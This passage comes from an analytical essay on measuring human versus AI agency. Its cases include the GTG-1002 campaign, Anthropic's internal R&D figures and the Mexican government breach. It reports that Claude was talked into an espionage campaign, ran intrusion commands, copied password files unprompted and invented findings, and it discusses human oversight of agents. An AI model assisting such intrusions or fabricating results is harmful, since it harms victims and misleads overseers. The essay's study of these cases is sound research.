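If neither the person nor the AI can achieve anything alone, but together they achieve the whole result, each gets half the credit, no matter how many commands the AI issued. If the person alone could achieve 0.2 of the result, the AI alone nothing, and both together 1, the person adds 0.2 when joining first and 1 when joining second. The person's share is the average of the two, 0.6, and the AI's share is the remaining 0.4.

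Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions. The credits must add up to the whole result. Parties that always add the same amount must get the same credit, and a party that never adds anything must get none. When two separate results are combined, each party's credit must equal the sum of its credits for the two.

The rule can be used to check Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent. If both parties together achieve 1, the AI's value reaches 0.8 only if v(AI) exceeds v(person) by at least 0.6. Claude would have needed to achieve at least 60 percent of the campaign's result without any people, even if the group could have achieved nothing without Claude. But people chose the targets, built the scaffold and talked Claude into taking part. If Claude would have achieved nothing without them, its value cannot exceed one half. Anthropic's figure therefore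 makes sense only as a share of the work.

One objection to using the rule for real attacks is that it depends on events that did not happen. Nobody knows what GTG-1002 would have achieved without Claude, and the answer depends on how much time the group would have had. A well-resourced state group might have managed the whole campaign by hand in a year, in which case v(person) is 1 and Claude's value is zero. In a single night, it might have achieved almost nothing alone, in which case Claude's value is nearly one half.

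The values also depend on how the investigator divides the parties. If the model, the operator and the programmer who built the scaffold are each indispensable, each gets a third of the credit. Counting the two people as one party would raise the AI's share to a half, and counting ten indispensable instances of the model against one person would raise it to 91 percent. Failed operations are also a problem, because a result of zero leaves no credit to divide, and most of GTG-1002's attacks failed.

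The most serious objection to using the Shapley value to measure autonomy is that it credits indispensable parties even if they decide nothing. A port scanner that an attack needed would get as much credit as the person who ran it. If a group cut its approvals from a hundred to one, the values would not change as long as the last approval was still necessary. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to think about how much AI mattered to an attack, but it cannot show whether people did less of the directing.

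### Code and research at Anthropic

The same questions arise with lawful work, for which a company has much better records. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, reports that Claude made over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. The two figures are compatible because they count different things.

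The first figure is a percentage of contributions to the codebase, and a contribution could mean a line of code or an approved change. If Claude writes one new feature of 950 lines and engineers make ten fixes of five lines each, Claude has contributed 95 percent of the lines but 9 percent of the changes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used a more specific unit. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, which excludes drafts that engineers threw away.

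The research figure comes from rating tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's involvement.

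The grades use a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The headline figure therefore depends on the threshold. Claude reached level 4 in about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It reached level 3 or higher in more than 90 percent and level 5 in none. Anthropic could have published any of these three figures as the AI's share of its research. The code figure is so much higher than 26 percent because Claude can write all of the code in a task that rates only a 3, for example when an engineer tells it exactly which function to write and then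 checks the result.

The two figures also cover different parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and running the infrastructure. The code share covers only part of the engineering. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, uses consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, to explain why the step from collaborating to leading matters. Such a decision might produce no code.

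Both percentages have weaknesses. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic had a Claude model rate work done with Claude. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor these measures, which should help. The result also depends on how much weight each category gets. If Anthropic gave all 378 of the most detailed categories equal weight, 26 percent would be about 98 kinds of task, some of which might take up far more of the company's time than others.

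The code figure can be inflated in the same way as a count of commands. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from the amended filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, and Claude wrote everything else, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98 percent. Claude's share could therefore exceed 90 percent even if people wrote as much code as before.

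A writer on Redwood Research's blog had already guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic's August report broadly supports the guess. By then Claude was writing most of the merged code, but the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

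Journalists changed the wording of the code figure too. LeMagIT's headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) translates as "90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude." The filing's figure is a percentage of the code that people and Claude added to the company's whole codebase in one month. It excludes code from earlier years, when people wrote far more of it.

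Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have also tried to estimate AI's contribution to the outcome at Anthropic. They spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, and that they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

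That 80 percent is a share of the acceleration, though a reader could easily take it for a share of the progress. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration is half of the current pace, and 80 percent of that half is 40 percent. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. Applying the same 80 percent across that range puts AI's contribution at 7 to 52 percent of the current pace.

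## How can the human part be measured?

An agent can issue 99 percent of the commands in an operation whether its operator checks on it every minute or goes home after starting it. The AI's share of the work is therefore a poor measure of how much direction it needed. To measure that, an investigator has to count and time people's actions.

### Interventions, unattended stretches and gates

An intervention is any point at which a person instructs, corrects, approves or stops the AI during an operation. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of AI work, such as per 100 actions, per hour of running time or per operation. An unattended stretch is the time or number of actions between one intervention and the next.

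The same intervention rate can describe very different operations. Suppose an agent carries out 600 actions and its operator intervenes six times. If the operator steps in at regular intervals, the agent never works alone for much more than 100 actions. If all six interventions come during the first 20 actions, while the operator is getting the agent started, the agent works alone for the other 580. The rate is one intervention per 100 actions in both cases, so an investigator should also report the median and longest stretches without an intervention.

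Decision gates are easier to count than other interventions because the software usually records each request and the answer. How the operator answered also matters, since someone who approved 40 requests, each within two seconds, probably did not read them.

Interventions also differ in how much direction they contain. An instruction gives the agent a task, which can be as vague as "find something valuable" or as precise as a single command. A correction changes what the agent is already doing, usually because it has made a mistake. An approval lets the agent go ahead with its own proposal, so the agent does the planning and the person keeps a veto.

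Watching without stepping in is not an intervention and usually leaves no record, although a watcher who sees no reason to step in has made a kind of decision. In the invented freight company example, the crew member with the switch never used it, so the agent's log would look the same if that person had slept all night.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke into nine Mexican government organisations, including the federal tax authority. The security firm Gambit Security investigated and published its technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, in April. Investigators had recovered material from the attacker's servers, so they could count what the attacker typed as well as what the AI did.

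SOCRadar, another security company, summarizes Gambit's report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). According to this summary, Claude Code generated about 75 percent of "remote command execution", and 1,088 prompts from the attacker produced 5,317 AI-executed commands in 34 sessions. The AI therefore had a high action share, but the attacker wrote about one prompt for every five commands it ran. Gambit called the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation" (quoted in Miranda, *USMCA in the age of AI*, 2026).

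The figures of 5,317 commands and 75 percent do not have the same base. AI CERTs, a certification company, combines them, writing that the logs show 5,317 commands, 75 percent of them from the model. That can't be right if the AI executed all 5,317, because its share would then be 100 percent. The 75 percent is presumably a share of all the commands run on the victims' machines, whoever issued them.

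The 5,317 commands may not be the AI's part of that total, because Claude Code also runs commands on its user's own computer, for example to test a script. If they are, the total would be about 7,090, and the attacker or ordinary software would have issued the other 1,770 or so. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) gives the same counts of prompts and commands, but neither summary gives the total behind the 75 percent.

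How much the human seems to have steered the operation also depends on whether prompts are counted per session or per day. The attacker averaged 32 prompts per session, which suggests someone sitting at a keyboard. Over about seven weeks, the same prompts average about 22 a day, which sounds like occasional supervision.

The attacker decided more in some prompts than in others. Miranda quotes one that began "Make a Python or something like that", after which Claude built a web application for looking up taxpayers. The attacker chose the purpose and left nearly all of the design to Claude. Elsewhere, Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes. The attacker may have corrected it repeatedly by pointing out each error, or Claude may have read the error messages itself and worked unattended the whole time. Only the times of the prompts could show which happened.

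SOCRadar reports that the attacker had prepared prompts and approved patterns of commands before the first intrusion. Approving a pattern in advance can replace dozens of later approvals, so the log would show no approval at a step that a person had already authorised. The attacker had also given Claude standing notes on techniques. After Claude gained full control of a civil registry server, it copied the file of scrambled passwords without being prompted, which Check Point found consistent with those notes. Counting only prompts would make that step look like Claude's own idea.

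Counting prompts can also exaggerate the human part. The attacker wrote a program that sent data from 305 servers at the tax authority to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports. Check Point says the attacker used these reports to give new Claude sessions their tasks. Someone who forwards one model's recommendation to another has typed a prompt but may have added little beyond agreeing with it. Counting each report as an AI action would also raise the ratio from 4.9 to 7.3 actions per prompt.

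An AI can make important decisions even when a human steers it often. The industrial-security firm Dragos examined the case of one victim, a water utility. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Claude recognised one of the utility's servers as a gateway to industrial equipment, although nobody had given it any background on such systems. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in, but failed.

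Cybersecurity Dive also reports Gambit's finding that the attacker hacked into several of the organisations manually. The intervention rate does not include that work, since there was no AI activity to intervene in. An operator who does the hardest parts by hand could therefore have a low rate, so investigators need to report what people did themselves as well as how often they intervened.

Sources also disagree on how many people were involved. SOCRadar and Check Point describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breach to "a small group of individuals". The number of people doesn't affect the number of commands per prompt, but it does affect how much work each person could supervise.

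### Attention and fan-out

One measure from robotics is neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without its user's attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its user sets until it meets an obstacle. The user can ignore it until it reaches a turning point or runs into a tree, which tends to happen sooner when there are more trees.

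The formulas use neglect time (NT), which is how long the robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time the user spends instructing it.

Attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

Free time = 1 − attention demand

Fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

If a robot needs two minutes of instruction for every eight minutes of driving, its attention demand is 2/10, or 20 percent. The fan-out is 5, because the user can instruct one robot while the other four drive.

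Anthropic's two example tables for GTG-1002 list times that can be used in the formulas if we count Claude's running time as neglect time and the operator's minutes as interaction effort.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Attention demand | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw, shortest run and longest review | 60 min | 10 min | 14.3% | 7 |
| Exploiting a flaw, longest run and shortest review | 240 min | 2 min | 0.8% | 121 |
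| Database theft, shortest run and longest review | 120 min | 20 min | 14.3% | 7 |
| Database theft, longest run and shortest review | 360 min | 5 min | 1.4% | 73 |

One operator could therefore have handled between 7 and 121 agents. Pairing short runs with short reviews and long runs with long ones narrows the range to 19–31.

Free time in these formulas is Claude's share of the total time, which ranged from 86 to 99 percent. Fan-out is more useful at the top of that range, where a rise of only one point, from 98 to 99 percent, halves the attention each agent needs and doubles the number one person can run, from 50 to 100.

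The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which flatter the AI.

- Claude worked productively for the whole run. If it spent the second hour trying to use a password it had invented, its neglect time ended after the first.
- The tables include all of the operator's time. With a run of two and a half hours and a six-minute review, fan-out is 26. Another 20 minutes spent checking Claude's findings would reduce it to about 7.
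- The operator could switch between agents instantly, and no two agents needed help at once. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the measure assumes ideal conditions of this sort and ignores false alarms.
- Handling more agents did not make each one harder to handle. Olsen and Goodrich expect the opposite, because the user has to remember what every robot is doing.
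- There was enough work for all the agents. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets, so with one agent per target, most of the 121 would have had nothing to do.

The figure of 121 is therefore a calculated upper limit, not an estimate of what anyone did. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly by giving a user more robots than anyone could manage and counting how many are working effectively at each moment. An investigator with an attacker's logs could similarly count how many agents were active at once, but that would show only how many the operator used, which may be fewer than they could have handled.

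The formula can also be used in reverse. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measures how many robots a user can keep active and for how long, and calculates the interaction effort from that. This could help with real attacks, where the operator's attention rarely leaves a record. If one operator keeps ten intrusions going and each gets a new instruction every two hours, the operator can have spent at most 12 minutes per cycle on each, on average, and less if there were any breaks.

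Two weaknesses of the robot measures carry over to AI agents. First, a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time increases even though it is no more capable. Taking four hours over a one-hour job would inflate an agent's neglect time in the same way, so an investigator should measure unattended stretches in actions as well as minutes. Second, Olsen and Goodrich note that programming and reprogramming a robot is itself a form of interaction and can take far longer than the time the robot then spends working alone, a problem that also applies to building an attack scaffold.

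Neglect time also depends partly on the user. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before the robot detected any problem, for example when they saw it heading into a dead end. They add that users who don't trust a robot will intervene much sooner. Researchers can avoid this in a laboratory by giving the robot random starting points and goals and timing how long it keeps making progress. Someone investigating a real operation has only the times when the operator chose to step in.

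### How people supervise Claude Code

The best public data on those choices comes from lawful work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through Anthropic's API. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. This is close to an unattended stretch, except that the user may be watching throughout.

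The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Autonomy therefore appears unchanged when measured by the median but nearly doubled when measured by the 99.9th percentile.

Anthropic treats the 99.9th percentile of turn length as the better guide to where autonomy is heading, since it reflects the most ambitious uses. But this figure also depends on who is using the product. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If new users double the number of turns and all of theirs are short, the new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th, even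 if no existing user has changed anything.

Turn length falls when the model gets faster, as a share of time does, and also when an agent splits its work among several other agents. Anthropic warns against comparing turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs.

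Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes suggest that Claude needed less help, but a Claude model judged which tasks succeeded. Anthropic also does not say that the intervention figure covers only the hardest tasks, and a shift towards easier or shorter sessions could also have reduced the average.

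The study's most useful result for measurement is that more experienced users reviewed individual actions less often but interrupted Claude more often. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

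Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Either way, an investigator who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users gave Claude more autonomy, and one who counted only interruptions would conclude the opposite.

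People interrupt an agent for different reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in only 32 percent did the user supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. An agent that asks good questions will have shorter unattended stretches than one that guesses, so an investigator should record whether the person or the agent started each exchange.

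For the programming interface, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command. It had Claude rate nearly a million of these for autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it appeared to be operating independently. Claude then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions.

The scale seems to reflect whether a person was involved more than how much the AI decided for itself. Actions that tested a system's defences by stealing passwords and gaining extra privileges averaged 8.3, while routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0. Nobody was directing either, but the attack probably involved many more choices than a scheduled status check, which is closer to a port scanner than to an agent deciding how to enter a network.

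Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and says the ratings are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. Claude can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result later. It also sometimes wrongly identified human involvement, so the study's estimate that 73 percent of tool calls had a human in the loop is probably too high.

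Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) uses different measures, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions, and people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. When Claude made most of the planning decisions too, actions per prompt rose to about 16.

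Anthropic's count of actions includes reading and editing files as well as running commands. The Mexican attacker's five commands per prompt would be a higher figure on the same basis, so it may not indicate unusually close control. The number of actions per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. In the June study, novices got about five and experts about twelve, though much of that gap reflects differences in what they were doing. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step on its five-point scale of expertise added 9 percent, or about 41 percent between novice and expert.

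The June study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People intervene least in those sessions, so the study's averages probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has tried to judge self-driving cars by counting human interventions. From 2014 it required companies testing them on public roads to report disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the self-driving mode when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, it covered deactivations needed for safety. Companies had to describe the cause of each one, state whether the car, the driver, a remote operator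 or a passenger initiated it, and report the miles driven in self-driving mode.

Dividing miles driven by disengagements gives a simple score. In one early set of reports, the car-parts maker Delphi recorded 3,125 miles and 178 disengagements, or one every 17.6 miles. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. It also praised the state for publishing them, since the public had no other way to learn what happened in the tests.

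Miles per disengagement is a poor score for comparing companies. Suppose one company tests on a quiet motorway and tells its drivers to take over only if a crash seems likely. It records two disengagements in 10,000 miles. Another tests in a crowded city centre, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 200 over the same distance. The first company scores 5,000 and the second scores 50, but the second may have the better car.

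The rule could also be read in different ways. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new regulations, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The text of the old rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. A company that followed the text could leave out a takeover it considered merely cautious, while a company that followed the department's description would report it and get a worse score.

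The reports did not cover all driving either. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says the reports excluded private roads, other states, simulations and cars operating under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. A company could improve its score by moving difficult tests elsewhere, and its most mature cars would drop out of the data once they entered service. The department said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

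California has now dropped them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others to be phased in. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report miles travelled, certain system failures, hard braking during tests, and cases where a driverless car stops in traffic and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Except for hard braking, these requirements also apply to commercial service.

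The new rules count human takeovers only when a test driver responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The department removed the older count because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and mixed real failures with cautious decisions by drivers.

This mixture would also distort a ranking of AI-driven operations by intervention rate, because the same agent would look more autonomous under a reckless operator than under a careful one. California discarded precautionary interventions when its concern was safety, but an investigator studying autonomy should keep them because they show that a person was watching and could stop the agent. The investigator should count them separately from interventions the agent needed because it was stuck or wrong. For the Mexican breach, that would mean sorting the 1,088 prompts into those that set a new task, those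 that repaired a failure and those that only told Claude to carry on.

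## Which scales of automation came before AI agents, and why were they disputed?

Engineers graded how people and machines share work long before anyone had to classify an AI-driven attack. Most of their scales use levels of automation, which rank systems by how they divide work and decisions between person and machine.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better. Designers could then give each task to either a person or a machine, whichever did it better. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) describes scales of automation levels as a later development. These scales can also describe arrangements in between, such as a machine that proposes an action and a person who approves it.

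### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. They set out ten levels to describe the designs open to an engineer. Their original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually condense it to something like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
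| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

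The scale combines several distinctions. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, 5 and 6 in how the person gives permission, and 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. Two AI agents that both act without approval could therefore rank 7 and 9 only because one reports to its operator more often.

A decision gate corresponds to level 5. But the scale doesn't account for how often gates occur, so an agent that needs one approval in 6,000 actions would be rated level 5 at its gates, and so would an agent that needs 3,000. The scale also omits who set the goal and how difficult the task was.

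Mica Endsley and David Kaber published another ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the person, the computer or both. At "batch processing", for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out.

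Endsley and Kaber tested the levels on 30 people in a simulated control task. People benefited most when the computer implemented the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been implementing the actions themselves were worse at recovering.

### A grade for each function

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single rank with separate grades for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each grade ran from fully manual to fully automatic. A car's satellite navigation device, for example, can plan a route automatically while a person does the driving, a difference that a single rank would hide.

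| Function | What happens | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The device receives satellite signals and traffic reports | High |
| Analysing it | The device works out where the car is and how long each route will take | High |
| Deciding | The device suggests one route, which the driver may ignore | Medium (level 4 of the ten) |
| Acting | The driver steers, accelerates and brakes | None |

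A single grade for the device, such as "medium", would be wrong for three of the four functions. It would also hide what changes when someone improves the system. In a self-driving car that waits for its passenger to accept a route, the automation of acting would rise from none to high, while the automation of deciding would rise only from level 4 to level 5.

The agent in the invented freight company case would score high on gathering, analysing and acting. Deciding is harder to grade, because the agent made nearly every choice alone but had to ask permission at two points. Averaging those two decisions with thousands of small ones would give a grade close to the maximum and hide the approval of the break-in. An investigator therefore needs to grade the main decisions separately, in addition to grading the four functions.

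The model fits hacking imperfectly because an agent that scans a network gathers information by acting on somebody else's computers. Like the older scales, the model also has no grade for who set the goal.

### Driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Level 0 has no automation. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over when it alerts them. A level 4 car can bring itself to safety without help, though it drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 removes those restrictions.

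The steps between levels don't all measure the same thing. Moving from level 2 to level 3 means the driver no longer has to watch the road, and moving from 3 to 4 means the driver no longer has to take over when the system can't continue. Moving from 4 to 5 only widens the range of places and conditions in which the car can drive, without relieving the person of any further duty.

Specialists have also disputed where the levels should fall. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber thought level 3 should involve more human interaction, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the surroundings and the system.

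Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the speed or steering that its levels are supposed to cover.

J3016 also classifies a driving feature by the role its maker designed for the driver. If the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep, the feature is still level 2, even though nobody is watching the road. That makes sense for a standard that manufacturers use to describe their products, but someone investigating a crash or a cyberattack needs to know what the person actually did.

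### Three axes instead of one

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain that independence from people is not enough to make a system highly autonomous. Their example is a washing machine, which completes a whole cycle without human help but which few people would call highly autonomous. Their framework scores an unmanned system on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. It came from a working group that NIST, the US standards institute, had sponsored since 2003.

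The framework measures human independence partly by the share of the mission during which people interact with the system and the share of the plan they made in advance. It also includes the level at which people give orders, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors. Counting advance planning would help with AI agents, because an agent whose scaffold already contained the plan of attack would score lower.

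Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the knowledge they require and how much the system has to plan as it goes. The group proposed measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to the system by the number that would meet its objective. A robot on an open field can go anywhere, so its ratio is 1. An agent choosing among 200 machines on a network, four of which accept a stolen password, has a ratio of 50. If no choice works, the ratio is infinite.

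Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A wide bridge and a narrow one may each offer a single correct route, but the narrow one is harder to cross.

The framework also includes a reference table with a score from 0 to 10 on each axis. For human independence, the table has these entries:

| Score | The person's part | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
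| 10 | Almost none | Approaching zero |
| 7 | Sets strategic goals, and the system keeps the person informed | 6–35% |
| 4 | Sets tactical goals and approves decisions | 36–65% |
| 1 | Decides, and tells the system where to go | 66–95% |
| 0 | Controls the system remotely | Not given |

GTG-1002 does not fit any one row of the table. In Anthropic's example of exploiting a flaw, the operator's share of the total time was between 1 and 14 percent, which points to a score of 7 or more. But the operator approved the attack, which points to a 4. The table pairs approving decisions with being busy for a third of the mission or longer. An AI agent can work for hours between approvals that take minutes, so an investigator has to record the time and the type of control separately.

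Huang and colleagues asked whether designers could add the three scores. Systems that score 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6, all total 15. The second system needs much less human help than the first, but on a much simpler mission. The group generally thought that a single number oversimplifies autonomy. It also did not settle how much weight to give each measure, and for the time being allowed only weights of zero or one.

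ALFUS defines an unmanned system as a physical machine that acts on the physical world, so the definition excludes an AI agent inside a computer network. The reason ALFUS has three axes still applies to such agents, because an agent that works alone for six hours on an undefended server has shown less than one that does so on a closely guarded network.

### Who was arguing, and about what

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. It proposed that designers state which functions belong to the computer and which to people, and let that division change with the phase of a mission and the rank of the people involved. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) supported the recommendation in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* and added further objections.

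The argument resumed in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a paper by Kaber with replies from other specialists. Kaber, who had helped create one of the scales, conceded that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results. He still wanted to keep the approach and make it more detailed, partly because he found the levels convenient and nobody had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, researchers should at least consider abandoning the approach. Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended levels as useful, although both wanted better models.

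These people were mostly arguing about how to design systems that did not yet exist, while an investigator describing an attack wants to know who did what in a finished operation. Some of their objections also apply to the investigator's work.

### Objections that also apply to past operations

Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into two properties, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers controlled them closely. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

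This objection applies to attacks. In GTG-1002, Claude worked for hours at a time but invented some of its findings, so it had more freedom than its reliability justified. A single rank could not reflect both how long it worked unattended and how much correction it needed.

**The levels don't always form an order.** At level 6 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, the person and the computer share the work of generating options and selecting one. At level 7, the computer generates the options alone, but only the person selects. Level 7 is therefore higher only if generating options matters more than selecting one. The scale names ten of the 81 (3⁴) possible ways to assign each of four functions to the person, the computer or both.

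Several airlines began with a policy that ranked cockpit automation in strict levels, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. The airlines later dropped the ranking because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. For example, a plane using only the automatic throttle can't be ranked above or below one using only the autopilot.

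Investigators will face the same difficulty. One agent might choose its own victim but need approval to break in, while another is given a victim's name and breaks in without asking. Neither is clearly more autonomous. An investigator can safely rank one operation above another only if the AI had at least as large a part in every function and a larger part in at least one. Otherwise, the investigator has to report both profiles or state which function counts for more.

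**A system can be at several levels at once.** The 2012 task force pointed out that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer. That division can also change during the mission. Huang and colleagues had left open whether an ALFUS score should describe a system in general or at a particular moment.

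This means an investigator can't give the whole operation a single label, but can still grade individual decisions. The log of an attack may show that at 2:10 an agent chose which machine to search without asking, and that at 2:40 it waited for approval to copy a database. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the first decision could rank at 7 and the second at 5.

**Autonomy depends on the task and the setting.** Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and the situation fit together, and is not a component that an engineer can install. A thermostat needs almost no help to keep a house warm, but a typical home model would not work outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform competently in every situation.

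This is a smaller problem when describing one past operation, because its task and setting are fixed. An investigator can say that an agent needed no help between reconnaissance and data theft on a particular network. The objection becomes serious when someone compares attacks on two very different networks, or concludes from one success that the agent could do the same anywhere.

### Objections that concern only design

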